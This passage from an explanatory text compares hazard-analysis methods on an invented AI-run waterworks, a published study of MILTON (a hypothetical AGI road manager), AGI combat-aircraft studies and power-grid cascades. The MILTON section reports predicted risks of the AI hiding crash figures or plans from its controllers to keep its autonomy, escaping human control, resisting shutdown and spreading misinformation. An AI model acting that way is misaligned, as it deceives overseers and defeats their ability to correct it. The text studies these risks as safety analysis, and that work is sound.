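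The rule identifies no key tasks in the waterworks. The mean status is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so a task would need a status above 1.09 to count as key, but the highest is 1.00. The same rule applied to betweenness gives a threshold of 0.30, which monitoring exceeds and pumping misses by less than 0.01. With only five nodes, whether any task counts as key depends on the measure chosen, so an analyst should treat the rule as a hint about where to look first.

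### Removing one link

The ranking by betweenness suggests protecting quality monitoring. Buying a better analyser, even one that worked perfectly, would not help if its readings never reached the control room.

Removing the link from D to E, the only link into operator supervision, shows the problem. The operators then receive nothing from the other four tasks, although they can still send instructions to the pumps and the dosing controller. The density falls only from 0.40 to 0.35. Monitoring's betweenness falls from the highest in the network to zero, even though all its instruments still work.

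An analyst can compare this break with others by counting the ordered pairs of tasks that still have a route between them. The intact network connects 16 of the 20 pairs.

| Link removed | Pairs still connected |
|---|---|
| D to E | 10 |
| A to B | 12 |
| C to D | 13 |
| E to B | 13 |
| B to C, B to D, D to C or E to C | 16 |

The count is a useful first check, but the last row makes the system look safer than it is. Without the link from B to C, there is still a route from pumping to dosing through quality monitoring, but the technician has no reason to pass the pumping schedule on to the dosing controller. Without the link from D to C, operators could enter the chlorine readings by hand, but this would take minutes instead of seconds. A route on the diagram shows only that two tasks are connected, so the analyst also has to check what information travels along it and how quickly.

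### EAST-BL: what goes missing, and what follows

In EAST-BL, the analyst lists the information that each link in the task and social networks should carry. For each item, she asks what could happen if it didn't arrive, then proposes a safeguard. The results for D to E might be as follows.

| Information that does not arrive | Resulting risk | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine level | The operators let the dosing controller continue to underdose | A separate display connected directly to the analyser |
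| Time of the reading | The operators treat an old reading as current | A time beside every reading and an alarm when it is out of date |
| State of the analyser | The operators trust a reading taken while the analyser was being cleaned | Automatic marking of readings taken during maintenance |
| Cloudiness of the water | The operators don't realise that the usual dose may be too weak | A cloudiness alarm in the control room |

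With four items on each of the eight links, the full task table would have 32 rows. Stanton and Harvey found 137 risks from 31 links, or about 4.4 per link. One predicted risk was that the Hawk pilots might not report near misses to the "duty holder", the officer personally accountable for the risk to life. The expert told the researchers that pilots differed in what they reported because they disagreed about what counted as a near miss. Although this is one person's recollection, it supports the prediction.

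The total of 137 includes much repetition. When the researchers broke the link between issuing the risk document and revising the safe flying height, the loss of the document, the risk to life, the likelihood and the severity all meant that nobody revised the height. Many of the safeguards just reverse the risk. For example, if pilots might not receive documents, the safeguard is that pilots must receive documents. An engineer at the waterworks would still have to decide how to put such a safeguard into practice, as she would with an STPA constraint that specifies only what must not happen.

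The study's best-known finding is that risk can move from one group to another. Flying higher makes the exercise safer for the pilot, but a Hawk at that height imitates a sea-skimming missile poorly. The ship's crew therefore get less realistic training, which could put them in more danger in a real attack. The researchers also mention this possible harm in their background account of the exercise, so it is unclear how much breaking links contributed to the discovery. The method did put both effects in one table, where a person responsible only for aircraft would have seen them.

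Similar trade-offs could arise at the waterworks. If the company cuts its electricity bill by pumping mainly at night, the link from B to C has to carry a much more uneven flow to the dosing controller. The saving appears in one department's budget, while another department takes on the extra dosing risk.

Stanton and Harvey don't break links in the information network. They argue that information never fails on its own, because some agent or task must have failed to use it or pass it on. That seems reasonable when nobody sends a report, but it fits a learned controller less well. Suppose retraining weakens the connection the dosing policy makes between cloudy water and the need for more chlorine. Every agent still communicates and every task still receives its data, but the link between two pieces of information has weakened inside the model. The analyst could record this as a failure of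 the dosing task, but none of the eight links would prompt her to do so.

The method also breaks only one link at a time, and Stanton and Harvey recommend studying several failures at once. In the waterworks, removing either the link from B to C or the link from B to D leaves all 16 pairs connected, but removing both leaves only 10, the same number as removing the link from D to E. Both links start at the pump scheduling software, so a single fault in its network connection could break them together. Eight links make 28 pairs of links to examine, and the Hawk study's 31 links would make 465. It would be quicker to look for links that share a cable, a computer or an overworked person, and break those together.

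### Net-HARMS: late, wrong and badly communicated

When the link from D to E breaks, the operators' screen may go blank or keep showing the last reading it received. An EAST-BL table records both as "information not communicated", although the frozen reading is much more dangerous because the operators might not notice it, as they would a blank screen.

The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) helps the analyst consider more ways a task can go wrong. It began in Australian outdoor education, and Dallat, Salmon and Goode published it in 2018. *Injury in the Wild* (Dallat and Salmon, 2017) reports a survey of 97 practitioners in that sector, who mostly assessed risks in the activity, the venue and the group, although accidents often have earlier causes. In one kayaking accident, winds reached 110 kilometres an hour and the supervising staff did not know about the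 gale warning. The organisers had based their risk assessment on surfing and left out wind strength.

Net-HARMS has three main steps:

1. Break the overall goal into tasks and subtasks, and note the order in which people do them. This is called hierarchical task analysis.
2. Go through a standard list of risk modes for each task, and record any credible risks, their consequences and possible safeguards. The analyst may also rate each risk's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high.
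3. Draw the tasks as a network, and find what each risk would do to the tasks linked to it.

In the published example, the goal was to run a five-day rafting and camping trip for a school. The trip had 54 tasks in five phases, from establishing the need for it to reconciling the budget afterwards.

The table shows risk modes from Dallat and Salmon's worked examples, with an invented equivalent for reporting chlorine readings to the operators.

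| What goes wrong | On the school trip | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| The task happens too late | Staff get their briefing on the bus | Readings reach the operators after 40 minutes |
| The task does not happen | The supervisors never discuss what they expect of each other | Nobody reports the readings |
| Somebody does the task inadequately | The planners choose activities without checking distances or rapids | A dirty analyser gives a wrong reading |
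| The tool does not suit the job | The organisers use an off-the-shelf crisis plan in a remote area | The company copies its alarm limits from another plant |
| Somebody makes a poor choice | The coordinator picks a route out of personal preference | A manager has samples taken at the most convenient tap |
| Some people do not get the information | Some staff never see the crisis plan | The night shift is missing from the alarm list |
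| The communication is inadequate | Staff get a poor explanation of the crisis plan | The alarm gives a code that the operators don't recognise |
| The surroundings interfere | Parents give consent in a noisy, distracting room | A noisy control room drowns out the alarm |

A wrong reading and a late one now have separate rows, and they need different safeguards. Checking the analyser against a laboratory sample could reveal the wrong reading but would do nothing about the delay.

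### The second pass

In the third step, the analyst looks for emergent risks, which Dallat's *Beyond Likelihood and Consequence* defines as new risks that arise when a risk in one task interacts with other tasks. The analyst takes each risk from the second step and considers its effect on every linked task.

Readings that reach the operators 40 minutes late can lead to underdosing. Suppose the plant aims for 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre and must not go below 0.3. At 10.00, the analyser reads 0.8. The dosing controller receives this reading at once, through the link from D to C, and cuts the dose enough to lower the level by 0.3. At 10.40, the same reading reaches the operators, who do not know about the controller's correction and order another reduction of 0.3. If the controller is not allowed to override them, the chlorine level settles at 0.2, which is below the minimum.

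The controller and the operators each made the right correction for the reading they had, so the correction was made twice. An analyst who listed the risks of quality monitoring alone would write only "readings arrive late" and would probably conclude that the operators respond slowly. To find the double correction, the analyst has to consider monitoring, dosing and supervision together.

Hutchinson, in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, quotes the developers of Net-HARMS as saying that emergent risks need their own safeguards. Here, the safeguard against the original risk is faster reports. The emergent risk is a double correction, which even a five-minute delay could cause, so the operators need to know what the dosing controller has done since the reading.

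In the waterworks, dosing (C) sends its information to quality monitoring (D), and no link goes directly from C to E. Adding one would raise the density to 0.45 and keep 16 pairs of tasks connected if the link from D to E broke. The operators would then know the dose but not the resulting chlorine level, so they would still need a second source of readings.

### Why the second pass finds so many risks

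For the school trip, the second pass identified 1,131 emergent risks in the design, planning and review tasks and 232 in running the trip. Hutchinson reports that emergent risks outnumbered the original task risks by 5.8 to 1. The developers called this "sobering", since existing methods do not cover emergent risks.

That ratio depends partly on how many links the analyst draws. If an analyst at the waterworks recorded one risk for each of the eight modes in each of the five tasks, she would have 40 task risks. The tasks have eight outgoing links in total, so following each risk along its task's links would give 64 emergent risks. The ratio of 1.6 would come entirely from the number of links she had drawn. A ratio of 5.8 suggests a more heavily connected map, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a school trip is.

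The same caution applies to the difference between planning and delivery. The 35 tasks in design, planning and review average about 32 emergent risks each, compared with about 12 for the 19 tasks in delivery. The developers conclude that the early stages have the greatest potential to introduce risk. They may well be right, but early tasks may also have more links to later ones, which would raise their scores whatever their risks were.

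Even so, the result shows a weakness in the five-task waterworks, which covers only daily operation and leaves out choosing the supplier, training the dosing policy, setting the alarm limits and deciding how many people work at night. An alarm limit that is too low affects monitoring, supervision and dosing every day until somebody changes it. A fuller analysis would include these tasks, but the table would be much longer. McLean and colleagues kept their task network at the level of broad activities, such as monitoring the roads, which shortens the work but can hide problems within an activity.

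In their first test of Net-HARMS, its developers found that it predicted almost all the risks that featured in a set of real accidents. But Hulme, Stanton and colleagues later rated its reliability and validity as weak to moderate in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (2021).

### Removing nodes from the abstraction hierarchy

Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes applies the same idea to the abstraction hierarchy, the map that links a system's purposes to its functions and equipment. The analyst removes one node at a time and follows its links upwards to see which functions and purposes depend on it.

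In the hierarchy for safe drinking water, removing the storage basin affects both storage and disinfection, because the basin holds water while the chlorine works. The dosing pump may still inject the right amount of chlorine, but the water would reach customers before the chlorine had finished disinfecting it. The five-task network does not include the basin, so an analyst using EAST-BL might never think of this.

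She can also remove a node near the top. Suppose the managers stop judging the plant by the chlorine concentration at the tap and look only at how many customers they have had to tell to boil their water. The equipment still works, but the company now learns about a problem only when it is serious enough for a public warning. The lines down from the missing measure lead to the chlorine analyser. It no longer serves any measure that the managers look at, so it could be among the first things removed in budget cuts.

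Breaking a node removes it entirely, but real equipment usually deteriorates. If a basin holds 1,000 cubic metres and the plant sends out 500 an hour, the water stays for about two hours. If sediment fills a quarter of the basin, the water stays for only an hour and a half, and the chlorine may have too little time to work. The hierarchy contains no volumes or times, so the analyst has to add "partly blocked" as a possibility.

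Analysts can also remove nodes from task and social networks. Stanton and Harvey note that earlier researchers did this to study how well a network's structure survived, not to predict specific risks. Removing quality monitoring from the waterworks network would break all four of that task's links at once, but this adds little because a plant that nobody monitors is obviously bad. Breaking the links separately reveals less obvious problems, such as a plant with good monitoring but uninformed operators.

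### What each method leads the analyst to find

The table shows whether each method's procedure would prompt an analyst to look for a given fault. An experienced analyst might think of any fault with any method, or without a method. The entries are judgements based on the procedures, not test results.

| Fault at the waterworks | STPA | EAST-BL | Net-HARMS | Broken Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings never reach the operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
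| Readings arrive 40 minutes late | Yes | Not directly | Yes | No |
| The operators get no reports of dose changes because nobody planned any | Yes | No | Possibly, in the second pass | No |
| The dosing controller has correct readings but chooses a bad dose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The storage basin is out of service | Only through its effect on a command | Only if a report about it goes missing | Only if one of the tasks depends on it | Yes |

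STPA does well here partly because the waterworks has clear controllers and commands. The operators can overrule the dosing controller, so an analyst drawing the control structure would ask what feedback they get about its actions, and would find none. In EAST-BL, the analyst can break only links that are already in the diagram. A link missing from the plant is also missing from the diagram, and the procedure does not require an instruction from E to C to be matched by a report from C back to E.

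The networks are more useful where nobody is giving orders. The laboratory technician's daily telephone call with the operators is not a command, so it might not appear in a simple control diagram, but it would appear in the social network because they communicate. McLean and colleagues count EAST-BL's coverage of the whole system, and not only the people closest to the danger, as a strength. STPA can cover the same people, but the analyst first has to describe what each of them controls.

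The two network methods differ in whether they use a list of error types. Stanton and Harvey consider such lists a relic of blaming people for accidents and present EAST-BL as a "radical departure" from them. They count STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, among the methods that contain one. Net-HARMS adapts its list of risk modes from an older method for predicting human error. Avoiding a list keeps EAST-BL simple but limits it to one kind of failure, information that does not arrive. If an AI controller acts at once on whatever it receives, wrong and late readings matter too much to rely on the analyst thinking of them unprompted.

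The analyst also learns more about consequences than causes from EAST-BL, as Stanton and Harvey acknowledge. From the row "chlorine level does not arrive", she cannot tell whether a cable failed, a contractor changed a setting or an operator closed the on-screen window. STPA's fourth step is better suited to finding causes. She could use the task and social networks to find who depends on the link from D to E, then write STPA loss scenarios for the ways it might fail.

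The two methods also differ in how much work they require. For the five-task plant, EAST-BL needs 32 rows for the task links, plus more for the social network. Net-HARMS, with the eight modes shown, needs 40 questions in its first pass and 64 in its second. With 54 tasks, as on the school trip, the same eight modes would require 432 questions in the first pass alone. A water company with a week for the analysis could start with the links into operator supervision, since those determine whether anybody would notice failures in the other links.

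## A published analysis of a future AI road-traffic manager

McLean and colleagues applied EAST-BL to a much bigger system than the invented waterworks: the AI road manager of 2050 from their workshops. They listed 363 risks that could follow if information failed to arrive in this system, which they called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network). Their paper includes enough of the underlying figures to check several of its claims, some of which are better supported than others.

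### Why they imagined a particular system

MILTON is an example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Several of the same researchers had already reviewed what was known about the dangers of such systems in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). They searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 articles. After removing duplicates and unsuitable articles and adding five from reference lists, they had 16.

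Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions and five used some kind of model. Two assessed existing risk management or legal standards, and one was a survey. The dangers they described fell into six groups: escape from human control, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics, inadequate management, and threats to humanity's existence. Only three articles described what the AGI would do.

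The total of 16 is low partly because the review excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their work. But the complaint about vagueness is fair. An analyst can break a link only if she knows what information should travel along it, as she does between a traffic manager and the police but not between "a superintelligence" and "humanity".

### What MILTON would do

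The state government would own MILTON and give it four goals:

- **Safety:** fewer crashes, injuries and deaths.
- **Efficiency:** less congestion and shorter journeys.
- **Environment:** lower emissions and less air pollution.
- **Economy:** a cheaper transport system that helps the economy grow.

MILTON would control driverless vehicles, road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems. It would reach everybody else through apps, social media, radio and the displays in their cars. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists would monitor it.

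The researchers divided the work into five tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AI system, managing the AI system, and managing public relations. People would monitor only the management of the AI system. MILTON would therefore run the roads itself, whereas Germany's ADA-PMB only makes recommendations to railway dispatchers.

### Who drew the maps and who broke the links

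Once the abstraction hierarchy was ready, six of the paper's eight authors met for two days and turned it into task, social and information networks. The other two reviewed the networks, and the six then checked them independently and revised them until everybody agreed. Four of the eight worked out which information each link should carry, and the other four reviewed the result.

One analyst, McLean, then broke the links and wrote down the risks. Salmon reviewed them, and the rest of the team commented. King sorted the risks into categories, which McLean checked.

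Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. The researchers explain that no one is developing an AGI to manage roads, so there are no experts to ask. Outsiders did review one of the team's main sources, the control-structure model of today's Australian roads from *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2023). Ten people from government, universities and industry went through a draft of the model level by level and pointed out missing actors, controls and feedback.

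Something similar would have been possible for much of MILTON's network, which includes insurers, police and ambulance crews. They know what information they need after a crash, whether people or an AI manage the roads.

### The three networks

| Network | Size | Links | Density | Key items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 tasks, with 37 sub-tasks | 15 | 0.75 | Operating the AI system; managing public relations |
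| Social | 33 actors | 546 | 0.51 | Personal apps; police; social media |
| Information | 41 pieces of information | 433 | 0.27 | The AI's behaviour; incidents; the AI's objectives; road users' behaviour; options the AI generates |

The analysts broke links between the five tasks only. The 37 sub-tasks could have up to 37 × 36 = 1,332 links among them.

Personal apps rank first of 33 on betweenness, while MILTON ranks eighth and is not among the key actors. McLean and colleagues infer that MILTON would probably have no direct connection with cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians and would have to influence them through apps and the media. They worry that it could use these channels to spread misinformation, for example in a campaign to get human drivers off the roads.

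The concern may be reasonable, but it does not follow from the network measures, which show how well connected each actor is, not what MILTON would use it for. The police score higher than social media on all four of the paper's measures, but this does not imply that MILTON would manipulate the public through the police.

An engineer might learn more from the poorly connected actors. Each actor's published in-degree is the share of the other 32 actors that send it information, so multiplying by 32 gives the number of senders. The police hear from 28 actors. MILTON's controllers, who are supposed to keep it in check, hear from nine, and its maintainers from five. If those links reflect how the team would work, the controllers would depend on few sources to learn of problems on the roads. A designer could have the police send them crash reports and the public send them complaints directly.

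### Two risks, from missing information to outcome

One of the safety risks arises if the crash and injury data that MILTON should send does not reach the state government. Suppose driverless cars start having a new kind of crash with each other. Without the data, the government does not notice the pattern and leaves its road safety policy unchanged, so the crashes continue. Each step is plausible, and an obvious safeguard is to give the government a second source of crash data.

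Police crash reports would need some thought as a source because, as McLean and colleagues point out, they now often serve legal purposes more than prevention. A report written to establish which driver was at fault may leave out what an engineer needs to know about the junction.

The second risk arises if MILTON's plans do not reach its human controllers. The controllers then cannot compare what MILTON intends to do with what they have told it to do, and they may lose control of it. Other rows describe the same problem for MILTON's behaviour, its reasons for decisions, its awareness, and its "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action.

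The plans might fail to arrive because a connection has broken or because MILTON has withheld them. The researchers allow for both, and suggest that MILTON might hide rising crash, injury or emissions figures to avoid losing some of its autonomy. In EAST-BL, both cases count as "information not transferred", although they need different safeguards. A second data line would solve the problem of a broken connection, but MILTON could send the same misleading figures down both lines. To guard against that, the controllers would need figures that MILTON does not handle, such as hospital admissions.

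Because of these risks, the researchers set a demanding design requirement that MILTON's controllers have access to its data, simulations and plans, so that they have the same information it does. MILTON must balance 37 sub-tasks, and it might also drop some or combine them in ways that make no sense to the people working with it. Controllers could not detect this from a display of the traffic alone.

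### Risks that do not need a broken link

In another row, the people managing MILTON fail to pass on its objectives, and MILTON "may choose to perform its own functions" and escape human control to pursue its own goals. The analysis does not explain why the first would lead to the second. A traffic manager that received no new objectives might keep using the old ones, or stop.

The paper's discussion of the instrumental convergence thesis could supply that step. This thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because they help it achieve that final goal. But the thesis applies just as much when MILTON receives its objectives on time, because an AI system told to reduce congestion would have the same reason to avoid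 being switched off.

The same is true of the paper's most striking prediction, that MILTON may, as it learns, conclude that the road system kills too many people, costs too much and harms the environment, and recommend eliminating it entirely. This could happen with every link intact, and indeed MILTON would need good crash, cost and emissions data to reach that conclusion. The researchers also imagine it lobbying governments, or persuading insurers to raise premiums for people who drive themselves. These ideas come from people who know both road safety and the AGI literature, not from breaking links, and an analyst could well follow them up.

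Such predictions would fit more clearly into STPA. A recommendation to close every road is an unsafe control action of the "given" type if the government is likely to follow it, and a badly specified goal is a possible cause. The analyst would then have to explain who could approve the recommendation and what would stop them from approving it.

### What the 363 risks consist of

The task links produced 141 risks and the actor links 222.

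| Category | Task links | Actor links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | None reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The category counts add up to 488 because one risk can belong to several categories. For example, if MILTON has no information on the status of connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so the risk counts in both categories.

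This overlap makes it hard to confirm McLean and colleagues' statement that more than 80% of the risks concerned safety and efficiency. The two categories contain 315 entries, which would be 87% of the 363 risks if no risk appeared in both. If the overlap were as large as the table allows, the share would be only a little over half.

The researchers also coded each risk by whether it would impede improvements to MILTON, to the road system, or to both. They describe the effect on MILTON's ability to learn as a core finding.

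| What the missing information would impede | Task links | Actor links |
|---|---|---|
| MILTON's own learning or improvement | 56 | 12 |
| Improvement of the road system | 23 | 163 |
| Both | 62 | 46 |
| Total | 141 | 221 |

These add up to 362, so all but one of the 363 risks fall under this heading. A category that includes almost everything cannot help an engineer decide what to fix first. This result also follows almost automatically from the method, since withholding information from any system that learns from it will tend to impede its learning. The breakdown is more informative because it shows that broken task links mostly affect MILTON, while broken actor links mostly affect the road system.

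The 73 public relations risks are more surprising, and the researchers say earlier work on AGI had not identified them. If the public hears too little about how MILTON is performing, people may stop trusting it, and the government may have to remove it. An analysis limited to sensors and signals could easily have missed this.

However, the prominence of public relations depends partly on how the researchers drew the map. They made it one of only five tasks, and its published degrees show that 7 of the 15 task links involve it. Whether removing MILTON would be harmful depends on the reason. It would be harmful if MILTON was saving lives and people rejected it because of a false rumour, but if MILTON was hiding crash figures, public distrust would be one of the last safeguards left.

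### Which actor links did they break?

The paper describes its social network inconsistently. According to the methods section, the researchers included only two-way interactions between MILTON and other actors, leaving out those between, for example, road users and driverless vehicles. MILTON has 32 possible partners, so such a network could have at most 32 × 2 = 64 links, but the researchers report 546.

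The individual measures must come from a much fuller network, in which police, drivers, insurers and the rest communicate with each other as well as with MILTON. If the only links were to and from MILTON, no other actor could have more than one incoming and one outgoing link, but the police have 28 incoming and 26 outgoing. In a network made up of all 64 links to and from MILTON, every route between two other actors would pass through MILTON, so its betweenness would be 1, but the published value is 0.024.

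(Even the figure of 546 is uncertain. Converting each actor's published degree back into a number of links gives 584, whether one counts links in or links out. Perhaps the table and the text describe different drafts.)

MILTON itself has 19 outgoing and 12 incoming links, or 31 in all. The number of risks per link depends heavily on how many links McLean is assumed to have broken.

| Links broken | Risks per link |
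|---|---|
| All 546 in the reported network | 0.4 |
| All 64 possible links with MILTON | 3.5 |
| The 31 links implied by MILTON's degrees | 7.2 |

The task links produced an average of 9.4 risks each (141/15), and Stanton and Harvey found about 4.4 per link in the Hawk study. A rate of 0.4 would mean that most broken links had no consequences, which is hard to believe when analysts using the method consider every item a link carries. All the actor risks printed in the paper also come from links with MILTON at one end. In their limitations section, the researchers say that they omitted interactions not connected to MILTON and present "only a sub-set" of the potential risks.

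So they almost certainly measured the fuller network but broke only the links with MILTON, which would be about 6% of the reported total. The 222 risks are still a usable list of what could go wrong when MILTON fails to send or receive something, but they do not cover the rest of the road system. For example, they leave out a police officer being unable to reach an ambulance crew, or a driverless car getting no signal from a cyclist. Such failures could matter more once MILTON is in charge, if people have stopped using the older ways of contacting each other.

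The discrepancy also affects how a designer should use the rankings. Personal apps rank first because they have many links with other actors, but the analysts apparently never broke most of those links. To find out what would happen if the apps failed, an engineer would have to break them herself.

### Why the count is not a measure of danger

The MILTON list describes 363 risks but includes no estimate of how likely each harm is or how bad it would be. A daily nuisance and a disaster that may never occur each count as one risk, so a system with 363 listed risks isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with 50.

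Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 183 safety risks would cause one death a year and that MILTON's escape from human control would kill 10,000 people. If the chance of escape were 1 in 20 each year, escape would cause an expected 500 deaths a year, nearly three times as many as the safety risks. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would cause an expected 10 deaths a year, about an eighteenth as many as the safety risks. The counts of 183 and 21 would be the same in both cases.

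The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divided the information. They listed crash data, incidents and hazards separately, so one broken link could produce three safety risks. Combining them as "safety data" would reduce the count to one without making the road any safer.

The rows printed in the paper are repetitive for the same reason. The six examples of efficiency risks all involve missing traffic status, the six environmental examples missing environmental data, and the six economic examples missing financial data. The endpoints differ, which sometimes matters because a bus company needs different help from a car driver. But an engineer could deal with many of these rows at once by making the traffic data reliable. Similarly, the five published risks about controllers not receiving MILTON's plans, behaviour and so on all lie on one link, so all five happen together if it fails.

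Researchers can ask experts about probability and severity directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on both in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give their views over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers in between. The ratings are judgements about broad risks, so a road authority could not use them to decide which data link to duplicate. The MILTON list is specific enough for that but does not rank anything.

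### The AI-run combat aircraft

The same group had also been studying an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft flown by an AGI. The first report, *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), used only Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) described an analysis with three methods. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reported results from Broken Nodes and EAST-BL and sorted the risks into five categories. The road examples below are invented and follow the ordinary meaning of the category names.

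| Category in the aircraft study | Possible example on MILTON's roads |
|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | MILTON misjudges the traffic and sends an ambulance into a queue |
| Goal alignment | It shortens journeys by sending fast traffic past schools |
| Super-intelligence | It changes the junction rules in ways that its controllers cannot follow |
| Over-control | Its controllers restrict it so tightly that it cannot route traffic around a flood |
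| Enfeeblement | Traffic officers forget how to run the signals by hand |

Salmon and colleagues believe that existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks. They say that conventional safety management has never had to deal with the goal alignment and super-intelligence risks, and that every risk category except performance needs new controls.

The claim of novelty is stronger for super-intelligence, because nobody has had to manage a controller that understands the system far better than all its supervisors. By contrast, safety managers already know that people who have to meet a target may neglect whatever it leaves out, and the simulated car that stopped on the slip road shows the same problem in a simple learned policy.

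The 2022 and 2023 papers both conclude that the most critical risks come from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance. Ranking MILTON's risks by number would lead to the opposite conclusion, because most of them involve roads becoming less safe or less efficient for lack of data. Calling a risk critical requires a judgement about how bad it would be, which the aircraft researchers made.

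The main conclusion barely changed when the team used three methods instead of one. That could mean the methods support each other, or that the same people brought the same expectations to each. The obvious test would be to give the aircraft's description to analysts who had not read the AGI literature.

Using more than one method has a clear advantage for analysing goals. EAST-BL identifies failures that arise when MILTON lacks information. With Broken Nodes, an analyst could remove "fairness to people who drive themselves" from the values by which the government judges MILTON, leave all the data flowing, and ask what MILTON would then be free to do. It might make the roads unpleasant for human drivers. McLean and colleagues raise this concern in their discussion, but they could not have reached it by breaking a link.

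### Controls, and other infrastructure

The 2024 aircraft study proposes controls on AGI developers, controls inside the AGI, and controls in the wider system, such as laws and monitoring. The group started with these three categories. They appear in the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes a three-year project to design and test controls of each kind and lists no publication later than 2020. The aircraft study therefore applies existing categories to a new case and should not count as independent evidence that they are the right ones.

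The researchers suggest a few controls for MILTON. Developers could train it on complete and varied data and design it to cope with missing information. People could check its conclusions when it has to guess. It would also need rules for resolving conflicts between tasks, such as minimum priorities, so that it could not abandon a task to save time. The researchers leave cyberattacks for later work because they examined what happens when information goes missing, not how it travels.

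Salmon writes in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* that researchers have done little work on how AI technologies interact with each other, or on the risks these interactions could create in the systems around them. He argues that safety controls should cover all these interactions as well as the technologies themselves.

Power and water are obvious places to extend the method, though the road results would not transfer directly. MILTON's public relations problem arises largely because millions of road users make their own decisions every day. Most water customers only turn on a tap, so a water utility would have fewer links with the public and more between its own machines. For a power grid, the analysis would also need to cover information that arrives late, since the overload in the invented town tripped a line even though every reading arrived.

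MILTON's network could also include other infrastructure. Its 33 actors include insurers, the media and local councils, but no electricity or telecommunications company. Driverless vehicles, electronic signs and roadside cameras all need power, and most need a data connection. A blackout could cut many of MILTON's links at once, just when traffic signals were failing and ambulances most needed clear roads. An analyst who added the grid operator would have to ask who tells MILTON that a district is about to lose power, and whether MILTON's vehicle-charging instructions could help overload the lines.

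## Tracing consequences, ranking hazards and choosing safeguards

A hazard analysis may list hundreds of ways an AI controller could cause harm, and a company has the money to deal with only some of them. Before choosing which ones to address, it needs to know how far the damage from each would spread.

### From one line to a blackout

Suppose three identical power lines share 240 megawatts (MW), 80 MW each, and an AI controller wrongly opens one of them. The other two lines then carry 120 MW each. If each line has a limit of 130 MW, customers notice nothing. If the limit is 110 MW, the same mistake overloads both lines. When one trips, the last line has to carry all 240 MW, so it trips too.

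Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. With *n* identical lines, the rule limits the total flow to (*n* − 1) times the limit of one line. Three lines with a limit of 110 MW each can carry 220 MW in total under the rule, so the flow of 240 MW was already too high before the controller acted. Real lines differ, and power divides among them according to their electrical properties, so operators have to simulate each loss separately.

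Operating a grid under the rule still protects it against only one loss at a time. With the 130 MW limit, the grid survives the first opening, but a lightning strike on a second line would put 240 MW on the third. The grid stays exposed until somebody closes the open line or reduces the total flow to 130 MW. There may be no alarm in the meantime, because no line is over its limit. An analyst should therefore check each switching command against the next failure as well as the present flows.

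It also makes sense to add the AI controller to the list of elements that can fail. When a line breaks, the grid loses that one line, but a failing controller could disconnect two within a second. A supplier's faulty update could reach every grid that uses its software.

### When services depend on each other

Damage can also spread from the grid to other systems and back again. Suppose the gas plant in the invented town takes its cooling water from the pumping station. The pumping station needs electricity, and so do the phone masts that carry line readings to the AI controller.

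At 18.00 a line is slightly overloaded, and the controller disconnects 10 MW of customers to relieve it. The disconnected circuits happen to supply the pumping station and the phone masts.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18.00 | The overload clears |
| 20.00 | The masts' batteries run out, and the controller stops receiving line readings |
| 21.00 | The water tank runs dry, and the gas plant shuts down for lack of cooling |
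| 21.01 | The northern lines have to carry the plant's 40 MW as well, and the controller cannot see it |

The command removed 10 MW from the lines but added 40 MW three hours later. An analyst who drew the system boundary around the grid company would have seen only the reduction at 18.00. To find the later increase, she has to ask what each disconnected customer supplies to others and how long its reserves last, then trace the effects on the recipients until the chain ends or returns to the grid. Once she has found the loop, the company can easily fix it by adding the pumping station and the masts to its list of protected customers.

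Spain and Portugal experienced a loop of this kind in April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. Voice systems then failed at power plants and local network companies, which slowed power restoration.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

More than 50 million people lost electricity on 28 April 2025, some for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes it to a combination of factors, and its summary of those factors does not mention AI. The blackout is a well-documented example of a cascade in a system run by people and conventional automation.

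It was a cascade of high voltage, unlike the cascade of overloads in the three-line example. Equipment can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines in Spain |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises |
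| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
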